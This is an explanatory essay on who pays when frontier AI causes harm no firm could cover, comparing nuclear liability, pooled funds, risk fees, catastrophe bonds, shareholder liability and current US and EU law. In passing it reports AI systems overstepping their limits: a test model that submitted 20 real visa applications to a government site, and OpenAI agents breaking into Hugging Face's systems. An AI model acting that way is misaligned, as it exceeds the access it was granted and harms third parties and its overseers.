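In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned the unspent money. They also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses. Expenses were about 70 cents for each dollar of compensation, somewhat less than the dollar or more that Shavell reports for accident suits in general. No American accident has been costly enough to trigger the levy.

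Prompt payment does not make an operator careful. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. Insurance pays $500 million, and operators then owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. If the operator that caused the accident has one reactor, it pays 1 per cent of the harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it. A safe operator with one reactor in another state pays just as much. Operators have other reasons to take care. Cleaning up the Three Mile Island plant cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid on claims. The NRC can also shut a dangerous reactor.

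### Is the cap a subsidy?

Operators do not pay to insure against damage above the cap, and critics call this a subsidy. *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy*, by the campaign group Environment America, argues that new plants would probably be uneconomic if operators had to insure themselves fully. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, published three years before the Fukushima disaster, agrees that the cap is a subsidy but values it at only about $600,000 a year for each reactor. Even $6 million a year would add just 1 per cent to the cost of power from a new plant.

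The Congressional Budget Office relied on engineering studies that estimated that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Suppose instead that a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident costing $200 billion, roughly the cost of Fukushima. The average loss above the cap would be about $18 million a year, which would add about 3 per cent to the cost of power, not enough on its own to make a new plant uneconomic. But insurers charge well above the average loss when they are unsure of a risk, and might refuse to cover this one at any price, so Environment America could still be right about what full insurance would do to the industry.

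### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japan is one of the few countries that never capped its nuclear operators' liability, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). Its power companies wanted a cap, but JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, explains that people living near the plants and the nation as a whole would have been unlikely to accept one.

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japanese law can excuse a nuclear plant's operator from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government did not apply that exception. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was therefore liable for compensation with no cap, although the law had required it to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for the plant.

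The government created a fund to keep the payments going, financed by government bonds and contributions from all of Japan's nuclear operators (Clifford Chance, 2011). By late August 2026, TEPCO had received almost ¥11.6 trillion (more than $70 billion) from the fund, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). That is about 60 times the ¥188.9 billion it received under its indemnity contract. Japan's Board of Audit reported in 2022 that TEPCO's repayments could take up to 42 years.

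TEPCO's shares lost about 90 per cent of their value within three months, and the state later took control of the company. Some shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf, and in 2022 a court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13 trillion, which no individual could afford. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025.

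The other power companies learned only after the disaster that they would have to contribute, so they had no financial reason beforehand to ask whether TEPCO's sea wall was high enough. A levy can encourage firms to watch one another only if they know about it in advance.

### Would AI developers police one another?

Friedman proposes such an advance commitment for frontier AI developers. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would have to pay the rest. He bases the proposal on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

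Suppose five developers have $200 billion each, and one causes $600 billion of harm. It could pay only a third of that on its own. Under Friedman's scheme, that developer pays $200 billion and the other four pay $100 billion each, so the victims recover the full $600 billion.

The scheme gives the developer that causes the harm no new reason to prevent it, because that developer loses $200 billion with or without the scheme. If a $3 billion precaution would cut the risk of the accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, it would save society $6 billion on average but save the developer only $2 billion, so the developer would not buy it. But each of the four rivals would save $1 billion. If each contributed $300 million, the developer would pay only $1.8 billion, so it would buy the precaution and all five would gain.

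Each rival would gain even more if the other three paid. With only five developers, the rivals could probably agree to share the cost. With 50, each rival's share of the damages would be about $8 billion, and the precaution would save it only about $80 million. Each would then have much less reason to investigate a careless developer itself rather than hope that another rival would.

The American nuclear industry provides some evidence that mutual monitoring can work. Its operators belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares good practice. Trout cites research that found the institute very effective. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute reported its concerns to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

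But the industry founded the institute in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident and four years after Congress introduced the levy. The prospect of paying for one another's accidents had not been enough to make operators do this sooner, perhaps because the levy was then only $5 million per reactor. Trout attributes the industry's success at policing itself partly to peer pressure, the threat of tougher regulation and the fear that one company's accident would destroy public trust in all of them. AI developers might share those fears, but they compete for the same customers, whereas many nuclear operators serve different regions. A developer might hesitate to help a rival that would use the help to overtake it, and might readily accuse that rival of being unsafe.

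Friedman thinks developers would respond to shared liability by agreeing on safety practices and sharing tools for keeping AI systems under control. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law if necessary. He also argues that developers would watch their rivals more closely if they expected those rivals to become more reckless under the scheme.

Friedman's simplest protection against recklessness is to make the developer responsible for the harm spend everything it has before its rivals pay. He would consider having the rivals pay sooner, because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to a breakthrough in safety. But if the rivals paid everything above $50 billion, the precaution in the example would save the developer only $500 million, and the rivals would have to contribute more than $2.5 billion to persuade it to take the precaution. Friedman suggests treating the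 rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay.

If the formula for dividing the bill were based only on computing power, model size and revenue, a developer that halved its risk without reducing any of these would still owe the same share. If a catastrophe left no working courts, none of the five would pay.

### A fee paid before the harm

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk before any harm occurs. The government would promise to pay for disasters that no insurer could cover. Developers would have to buy this indemnity for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. The fee would reflect the probability and cost of each possible disaster.

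Suppose a training run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster that would leave no courts working. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million, and halving the risk would cut it to $50 million. The developer would save that money whether or not a court could survive the disaster or a near miss happened first. A developer with $2 billion could pay the fee, but a $10 billion award for a near miss would bankrupt it.

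The fee can cover uncollectable harm because the developer pays for the probability of a disaster while the government can still collect the money. Its effect on the developer's care does not depend on the government's promise to victims. That promise would be worthless after human extinction, so for that risk the fee is simply a tax on danger. After a lesser disaster, victims would rely on the Treasury. Trout argues that a government could not credibly refuse to help them anyway, so it may as well charge developers beforehand.

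At the earlier figure of $80 quadrillion for extinction, even a one-in-a-million risk would mean a fee of $80 billion. The fee for a much higher risk would amount to a ban, because no firm could pay it.

The fee encourages only the precautions that lower it. Trout criticises the indemnity fees that American nuclear operators once paid, because the government based them on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. A careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one with the same adjusted computing power. To reward care, the government would have to base each developer's fee on risk estimates that account for that developer's precautions.

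### Keeping the experts honest

Trout would get the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, who know the most about their systems but would pay less if they understated the risk. The government cannot simply reward accurate answers, because it may never learn the true probability of a catastrophe.

He would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the other experts will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it proves more common than the experts predicted:

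score = log(actual share giving the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and experts also earn points for predicting the others' answers well.

Suppose experts are asked whether a system's risk of causing a disaster is above 1 in 10,000. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so suppose that experts who believe the risk is above that level expect 50 per cent of the group to answer "above", while those who believe it is below expect only 20 per cent to do so. The average prediction for "above" therefore lies between 20 and 50 per cent, and the average for "below" lies between 50 and 80 per cent. An expert who believes "above" expects 50 per cent to give that answer, and one who believes "below" expects 80 per cent to give that one. Each expects their own answer to be more common than the average prediction, and so expects to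 score best by answering truthfully. If 40 per cent of the group then answered "above", that answer would score about 0.3 and "below" would score about −0.1.

This works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest. Trout would ensure that the great majority of experts had no stake in the result. He would also either pay developers more for good answers than they could save through a lower fee, or ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. If the government ignored those answers, a developer would no longer gain by understating its own risk, but it could still exaggerate the risk from its rivals.

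Experts could also collude, so Trout would fine those who did and reward whistleblowers. He would forbid participants to survey experts themselves shortly before the official survey, since everyone could copy their predictions from the results. But other people already publish such surveys. Friedman cites one from 2023 in which the median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction, among more than 2,500 AI experts, was 5 per cent.

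Even honest experts can all overlook the same danger, and the scoring method will then reward them for agreeing. Small errors in the estimated probability would also change the fee greatly. For a $10 trillion disaster, the fee is $1 billion at a probability of 1 in 10,000 but only $10 million at 1 in a million. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing but says the studies so far support the theory.

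### Spending the fees on safety research

The fee's effect on a developer's care would not depend on how the government spent the money. Trout would spend some of it on research that helps developers reduce their risk. Developers tend to underfund this research because each can use the results without paying for them.

He recommends a matching rule called quadratic financing, which favours research that many developers find useful. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government then tops up each project's budget so that it equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers give $10 million each, the government adds $200 million, for a total of $250 million, but it adds nothing if a single developer gives the whole $50 million.

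The rule is also easy to abuse. A developer with a $50 million project could divide the money among five organisations it secretly controlled and collect $200 million from the government. Or five developers could agree to support one another's favourite projects. Trout says the rule would need protection against both. Fees the government spent on research would also be unavailable to victims, so taxpayers would have to pay for any disaster.

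### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide money before a disaster, so that neither the developer nor the government has to find it afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets so that the developer could not spend it on computing. The developer would pay the investors interest. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go towards the damages. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond ended.

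An independent index would rate each developer's safety practices, and safer developers would pay less interest on the bonds. AI Frontiers expects interest rates of 10 to 14 per cent a year, based on a 2 per cent annual chance that investors lose their money and a large premium for uncertainty. If five developers each paid $10 million a year in interest, the bonds would raise between $350 million and $500 million.

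The main objection is that the sums are far too small. Even $500 million is only 0.25 per cent of what Anthropic could pay from its own cash, and a developer that halved its $10 million annual payment by improving safety would save only $5 million. AI Frontiers calls its estimate a minimum and thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if the law required the bonds. Growth might be difficult because an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so investors would lose money on their bonds and shares at once. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

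Investors and developers would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power, would be faster, but the payment might not match the harm. Investors would not demand extra interest for the risk of extinction, because they would not survive to bear the loss.

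### Making shareholders pay

If a developer could not pay its victims in full, the law could make its shareholders pay the rest. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this for all companies in 1991, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to the shares they held. A small investor would therefore not have to pay for a rich one who disappeared, and nobody would need to know how wealthy the other shareholders were before buying.

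Suppose Anthropic owed victims $1 trillion and had only $200 billion. If shareholders had to cover the missing $800 billion in proportion to their holdings, they would owe about $44 for each of the company's roughly 18 billion shares, so somebody with ten shares would owe about $440. If the disaster had a 1 per cent chance of happening, a precaution that halved the chance would save shareholders $4 billion on average in these payments alone. Investors would therefore have reason to pay more for shares in a careful company. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims sued or when managers first learned that lawsuits were likely, so that shareholders could not escape by selling after an accident.

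The main objection, which the law professor Joseph Grundfest made in 1992, is that the shares would move to buyers who could avoid paying. A foreign fund beyond the reach of American courts, or a shell company with no other assets, could ignore the risk of liability and so would pay more for the shares than a solvent American investor. If enough such buyers existed, the share price would no longer reflect the danger, and victims would have to pursue shareholders who could not or would not pay.

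This may be less of a problem for AI developers than for most companies, because some of their largest shareholders are rich and easy to sue. Google has a large stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. In the example, the owner of a 10 per cent stake in Anthropic would owe $80 billion, which is less than a year's profits for Alphabet, Google's parent. Such owners would have a strong reason to ask about safety before investing, but also to sell their shares to somebody with fewer assets.

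## What does the law now do about AI harm that no firm could pay for?

No legislature has enacted shared funds, risk fees or shareholder liability for AI. As of December 2026, both the United States and the European Union rely mainly on ordinary lawsuits to make developers pay for a catastrophe. Neither sets a general cap on damages or requires a frontier developer to hold insurance or reserves, so in practice victims can recover only what the developer owns. An order to stop or withdraw a model works just as well against a company with no money, but governments have limited powers to issue one.

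### Who pays in the United States

Congress has not settled who pays when an AI system injures someone, so this is mostly a matter of state law. A victim can sue for negligence or under product liability, which makes the maker of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, often without proof that the maker was careless. Product liability's advantage for the victim is limited, because most states judge a product's design partly by whether the maker could have chosen a safer one at reasonable cost.

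It is also unclear whether an AI model is a product. American courts have often treated software as a service, and product liability rules do not apply to services. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge allowed the claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its chatbot expressed. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

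Developers and their customers may also dispute which of them should pay, since an agent's behaviour depends on both the company that trained it and the business that gave it a job. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents address who is responsible for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says it is "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to any harm.

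How much victims recover could depend on which companies are liable. If a start-up with $2 million uses an AI agent that causes a $500 million accident at a chemical plant, and only the start-up is liable, the victims can recover at most 0.4 per cent of their loss. If the model's developer is also liable and has $200 billion, they can recover all of it. Since January 2026, neither company can avoid liability in California by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though victims must still prove the rest of their case.

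### The task force's warning

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, seemed to announce a much stricter rule. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

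On 9 October the task force told developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy "any and all harm". Read literally, that duty has no cap and does not depend on fault. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force named no penalty or means of enforcement, although it described disclosure as a national security obligation. A statement like this also gives victims no new right to sue, and a company that has run out of money cannot remedy the harm even if told to.

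The measures that followed were milder. Hoefer reports that the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced AI.

In November the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report security flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). The proposal is mainly for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) mentions operators of critical infrastructure, who might otherwise fear legal trouble for describing an attack in detail.

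This would restrain regulators, but it would not cap liability, and a victim could still sue for damages. A developer that feared a very large award over a near miss would therefore have almost as much reason as before to hide the near miss.

### Proposals in Congress to make developers pay

On 30 September 2026 several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harms such as attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law.

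Congress has passed neither proposal. Clearer civil liability would help victims of a developer that can pay, and it might stop a rich developer from shifting liability to a customer with few assets. It would add nothing where the harm exceeds the developer's assets. Criminal liability could still deter the managers of an insolvent company.

### The Illinois bill that would have removed liability

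Illinois considered moving in the opposite direction. Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have excused developers from paying for "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. Harm qualified only if it involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if the model, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

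To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. It would write the protocol itself, without needing outside approval. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was merely negligent. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for AI models, or by letting a federal agency test its models.

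Suppose a developer with $200 billion negligently releases a model that attacks a city's water system without human direction. Under the bill, the developer would have owed $900 million if the attack did $900 million of property damage and hurt nobody, but nothing if it did $1.1 billion. An ordinary judgment-proof firm at least loses everything it has, but this developer would have kept its $200 billion. The bill would have removed liability for harms between $1 billion and $200 billion, where the developer can pay in full and the threat of a lawsuit deters best. It would have changed nothing for a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, since nobody could sue after one.

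OpenAI supported the bill, but Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic opposed it and that Anthropic's spokesman called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### What the states require instead

A week later, Illinois legislators passed a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 also lists duties to publish a report before releasing a new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, but it lists no duty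 to carry insurance.

The act takes effect in 2028. The state attorney general will be able to seek up to $3 million for each violation, which is 0.0015 per cent of $200 billion. The act gives private citizens no new right to sue, but it doesn't protect developers from ordinary lawsuits.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A victim's lawyer could use a developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of negligence. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

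Neither state requires a frontier developer to show that it could pay for an accident. California does require this of companies that test driverless cars on public roads, which must have insurance, a bond or their own funds to cover $5 million of damages. This is the kind of financial responsibility requirement that Shavell analysed, but it is for accidents that injure a few people at a time.

### Can the US government stop a model?

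An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The National Security Agency and a centre in the Commerce Department test the models, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

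The same month, the government showed that it could also compel AI firms to act. The administration ordered Anthropic to immediately restrict foreign access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds (Rozen 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). The Commerce Department based the order on export controls, which limit the technology that foreigners may receive. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July, after the department lifted the order. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

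An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that refuses the voluntary tests cannot be sure that the Commerce Department will not act against its next model. Being unable to pay damages would not protect the developer, because a wilful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

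Export controls are still an awkward substitute for a licence. They concern foreigners' access to technology, so they give the government no general power to decide whether a model is safe for Americans or for its developer's own staff to use. The department also acted against Anthropic only after the models were on sale. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what a model has to pass.

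Members of Congress have proposed giving the government more direct powers. In July, members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. In September, a bipartisan group of senators was debating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Rozen reported at the end of October that the senators had made no progress since.

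State courts already have some power to order a company to stop a dangerous activity, and California is asking a judge to use that power in its suit against OpenAI. But the state sued four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials would have to learn of a model's danger before they could block its release.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic has proposed letting courts decide when to block a model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the company was circulating a draft federal bill in October that would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages were at stake, and that would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The Next Web reported that the department would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the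 wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

The company made a similar proposal in a letter of 15 October to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had convened a panel of experts on AI safety in September. It suggested letting officials seek a court order against any model that a review had found to be a "serious risk". It opposed a requirement to build "kill switches" for entire models, saying it would be more effective to disable the particular agent causing trouble or cut off a particular customer.

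The choice between "serious" and "imminent" could matter a great deal. If evaluators find a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model will cause a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion, which most people would call serious. But a judge might well refuse to call such an unlikely disaster imminent.

Under either version, a developer could release its model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it, whereas a licence would require the developer to wait for permission. Both kinds of rule would bind a company that could pay no damages. They could also apply to a risk of extinction, because the court or agency would still exist when it had to act.

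Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again)*, reports that at the end of November Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. A mandatory check would restrain an insolvent developer only if failing it blocked the model's release. If the only penalty were a fine, the developer could ignore it as easily as a damages award.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

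From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software, including AI systems, as a product under strict liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). American courts have left open whether software is a product. The EU change comes from a new Product Liability Directive, which each member state has to write into its own law. Products already on the market by that date will remain under the 1985 directive.

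A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how people could foreseeably use the product, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements and how it might change if it keeps learning after release. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered a loss and that the defect caused it.

The directive eases the victim's burden of proof in difficult cases. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer of a defective product owes no less because a criminal also helped cause the harm.

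Under the directive, a developer owes nothing if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence could matter in an unprecedented disaster, though member states may withhold it for some kinds of product. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so volunteers who release an open model would owe nothing under it.

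Only people can claim, not companies. They can recover losses from:

- death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work

If a defective AI system shut down the power grid, a woman injured in the blackout could claim under the directive for her injury and the wages it cost her, but a restaurant company could not claim for its lost income. Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI either. Businesses have to rely on contracts or national law, which usually requires proof of fault. As under American law, a developer could therefore owe far less than the disaster cost.

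### Unlimited liability without insurance

The old directive let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive drops this option and does not let developers limit their liability by contract. Removing the cap could increase the most that a company with $200 billion would have to pay more than a thousandfold, but it makes no difference to a start-up with $2 million, whose assets were already far below the cap.

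The directive does not require insurance or reserves. If those liable are insolvent or no longer exist, it allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through an existing or new scheme, preferably without public money.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the system did. Both companies and individuals could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

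That proposal would not have created an insurance duty either, although the Commission planned to consider one after five years. In 2020, the European Parliament had recommended compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, combined with strict liability of up to €2 million for deaths and injuries from one accident. Today European drivers must insure a self-driving car like any other car, but no EU law requires AI developers to insure against the harm their models cause.

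The power to stop a model comes from a separate law, the EU's AI Act. It lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An insolvent developer might ignore the fine, but a withdrawal would still cut off its customers, except those who had already downloaded the model.

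In the table below, a dagger (†) marks the rules that would still bind a firm that could not pay, because a court or an agency can enforce them without collecting money.

| Jurisdiction | Who must pay | Cap or waiver | Insurance or reserves | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Left mostly to state law | None specific to AI catastrophes | Not required | Export controls†; voluntary tests before release |
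| California | Developer or user, under ordinary tort law | None | Not required of frontier developers | Court order if the state sues and wins†; no approval needed before release |
| Illinois | Developer or user, under ordinary tort law | None, since SB 3444 stalled | Not required | No special power; yearly audits under an act that takes effect in 2028 |
| European Union | Maker of a defective AI system | None under the new directive | Not required; states may set up compensation schemes | Commission can order restriction, withdrawal or recall†; no approval needed before release of general-purpose models |

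## When should advance rules or licences take the place of liability?

A licence can restrain even a company with no money, because it applies before any harm occurs. But an official has to judge a system that even its developer may not fully understand. Policymakers should therefore rely mainly on liability for accidents that a developer can pay for, and mainly on advance rules for disasters that nobody could pay for. Frontier developers should be subject to both, since they might cause either kind of harm.

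### Shavell's test applied to frontier AI

Shavell concluded in 1984 that the law was broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. He based this on four considerations: knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of escaping suit and administrative costs.

Developers' knowledge of their own systems favours liability. A developer has the training records, the internal test results and the engineers who built the system, while an agency has to ask for all of them. But officials know some things that developers do not. An intelligence service may know that a foreign state is trying to steal a model, and an agency that receives reports from every developer may notice a fault that each has seen only once. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) accounts for both kinds of knowledge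 by dividing the harm into a part that only the firm can estimate and a part that only the regulator can. If firms underestimate the second part, they take too little care even when they can pay for the harm, and a rule can correct their mistake.

The case for regulation is stronger when the harm would exceed a firm's assets, roughly $200 billion for Anthropic and perhaps $2 million for a start-up, because the firm could not pay full damages. Regulation is also more useful against hidden misuse than against accidents that leave a clear record, because those responsible for hidden misuse are more likely to escape suit. Hugging Face knew whom to contact after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but the victims of an engineered epidemic might never learn that a model had helped to create it.

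As Shavell notes, liability costs little while nothing goes wrong, whereas an agency has to pay its inspectors every year. This matters little for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers to inspect. If supervising them cost $500 million a year and halved a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the agency would just pay for itself. Supervising the thousands of businesses that use the models would cost far more and mostly prevent smaller accidents, so liability is the better choice for them on cost grounds.

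For the largest harms, inability to pay should outweigh the other considerations, because a developer's better knowledge is of little use if the developer has no reason to act on it.

### How rules and liability can work together

Shavell's 1983 model shows why combining advance rules with liability can work better than using either alone. Suppose ten developers have $100 billion each. An accident would cost $20 billion at eight of them and $100 billion at the other two, but the regulator cannot tell which two. A basic test costs $100 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. A further $300 million test cuts it to 1 per cent. The basic test is worth its cost at all ten developers, but the further test is worth it only at the two where an accident would cost $100 billion.

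A regulator limited to one rule for all developers would require both tests, because the average benefit of the further test is $360 million. The eight safer developers would each waste $100 million on the further test. Under strict liability alone, if victims won only 40 per cent of the time, those eight would skip the basic test, because running it would save them only $80 million in damages.

| Arrangement | Eight safer developers | Two dangerous developers |
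|---|---|---|
| Best for society | Basic test | Both tests |
| One rule, no liability | Both tests | Both tests |
| Strict liability, no rule | Neither test | Both tests |
| Rule requiring the basic test, plus strict liability | Basic test | Both tests |

The regulator can require less if firms are also liable for harm. The rule makes the eight firms run the basic test, and the fear of lawsuits makes the other two do more than the rule requires.

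Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that this result depends on courts never raising damages to make up for the cases that victims lose. If a court multiplied damages by 2.5, the eight would run the basic test without any rule. Schmitz proves that when all firms are equally rich and courts correct damages like this, using a rule and liability together is never better than using the better one alone. Using both can be better when some firms are much poorer. If four of the eight had only $1 billion, the basic test would save each of them at most $4 million in damages, so they would skip it whatever the court awarded. A rule would require them to run it, while liability would still influence the richer firms.

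AI companies differ greatly in wealth, but for harm that would end the courts they are in effect all equally poor, because none could be made to pay. In Shavell's model, adding liability to a rule then changes nobody's behaviour.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, favour combining regulation with liability for another reason. In their model, the firm can pay every claim but does not know how much care a court will require. Spending more on care makes accidents less costly and also makes a court less likely to find the firm negligent. If the firm has a fairly good idea of the standard, it tends to take too much care to avoid being found negligent. If it is very unsure of the standard, a little more care hardly changes its chance of being found negligent, and it may take too little. In the extreme case where a court decides by tossing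 a coin, the firm expects to pay for half the harm, so it would skip any precaution that cost more than half of what it saved society.

The 1987 draft of the paper gives genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty about what courts will require, and car accidents as an example of little uncertainty. AI is closer to genetic engineering, since courts have hardly begun to decide what a careful developer does. A minimum safety rule helps here because the firm knows no court will require less, so it expects a stricter standard and takes more care. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care because fear of a lawsuit makes the firm do more than the rule requires. But if the firm was already too cautious, the rule makes matters worse.

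Schmitz objects to this argument because the regulator in the model knows the ideal level of care and could simply require it, without using liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, also found that its proof needs a further, mild assumption. The practical advice is still better than the model behind it, because real regulators of AI do not know the ideal level of care and a modest minimum is easier to get right.

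### The argument of September 2026

After Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with him, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied that the companies were free to slow down but should ask for nothing in return. Constantin reports that Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel". He also told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". In his view, lawsuits and market pressure already restrain developers.

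Bessent complained about a "liability shield" in a CNBC interview on 21 September. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

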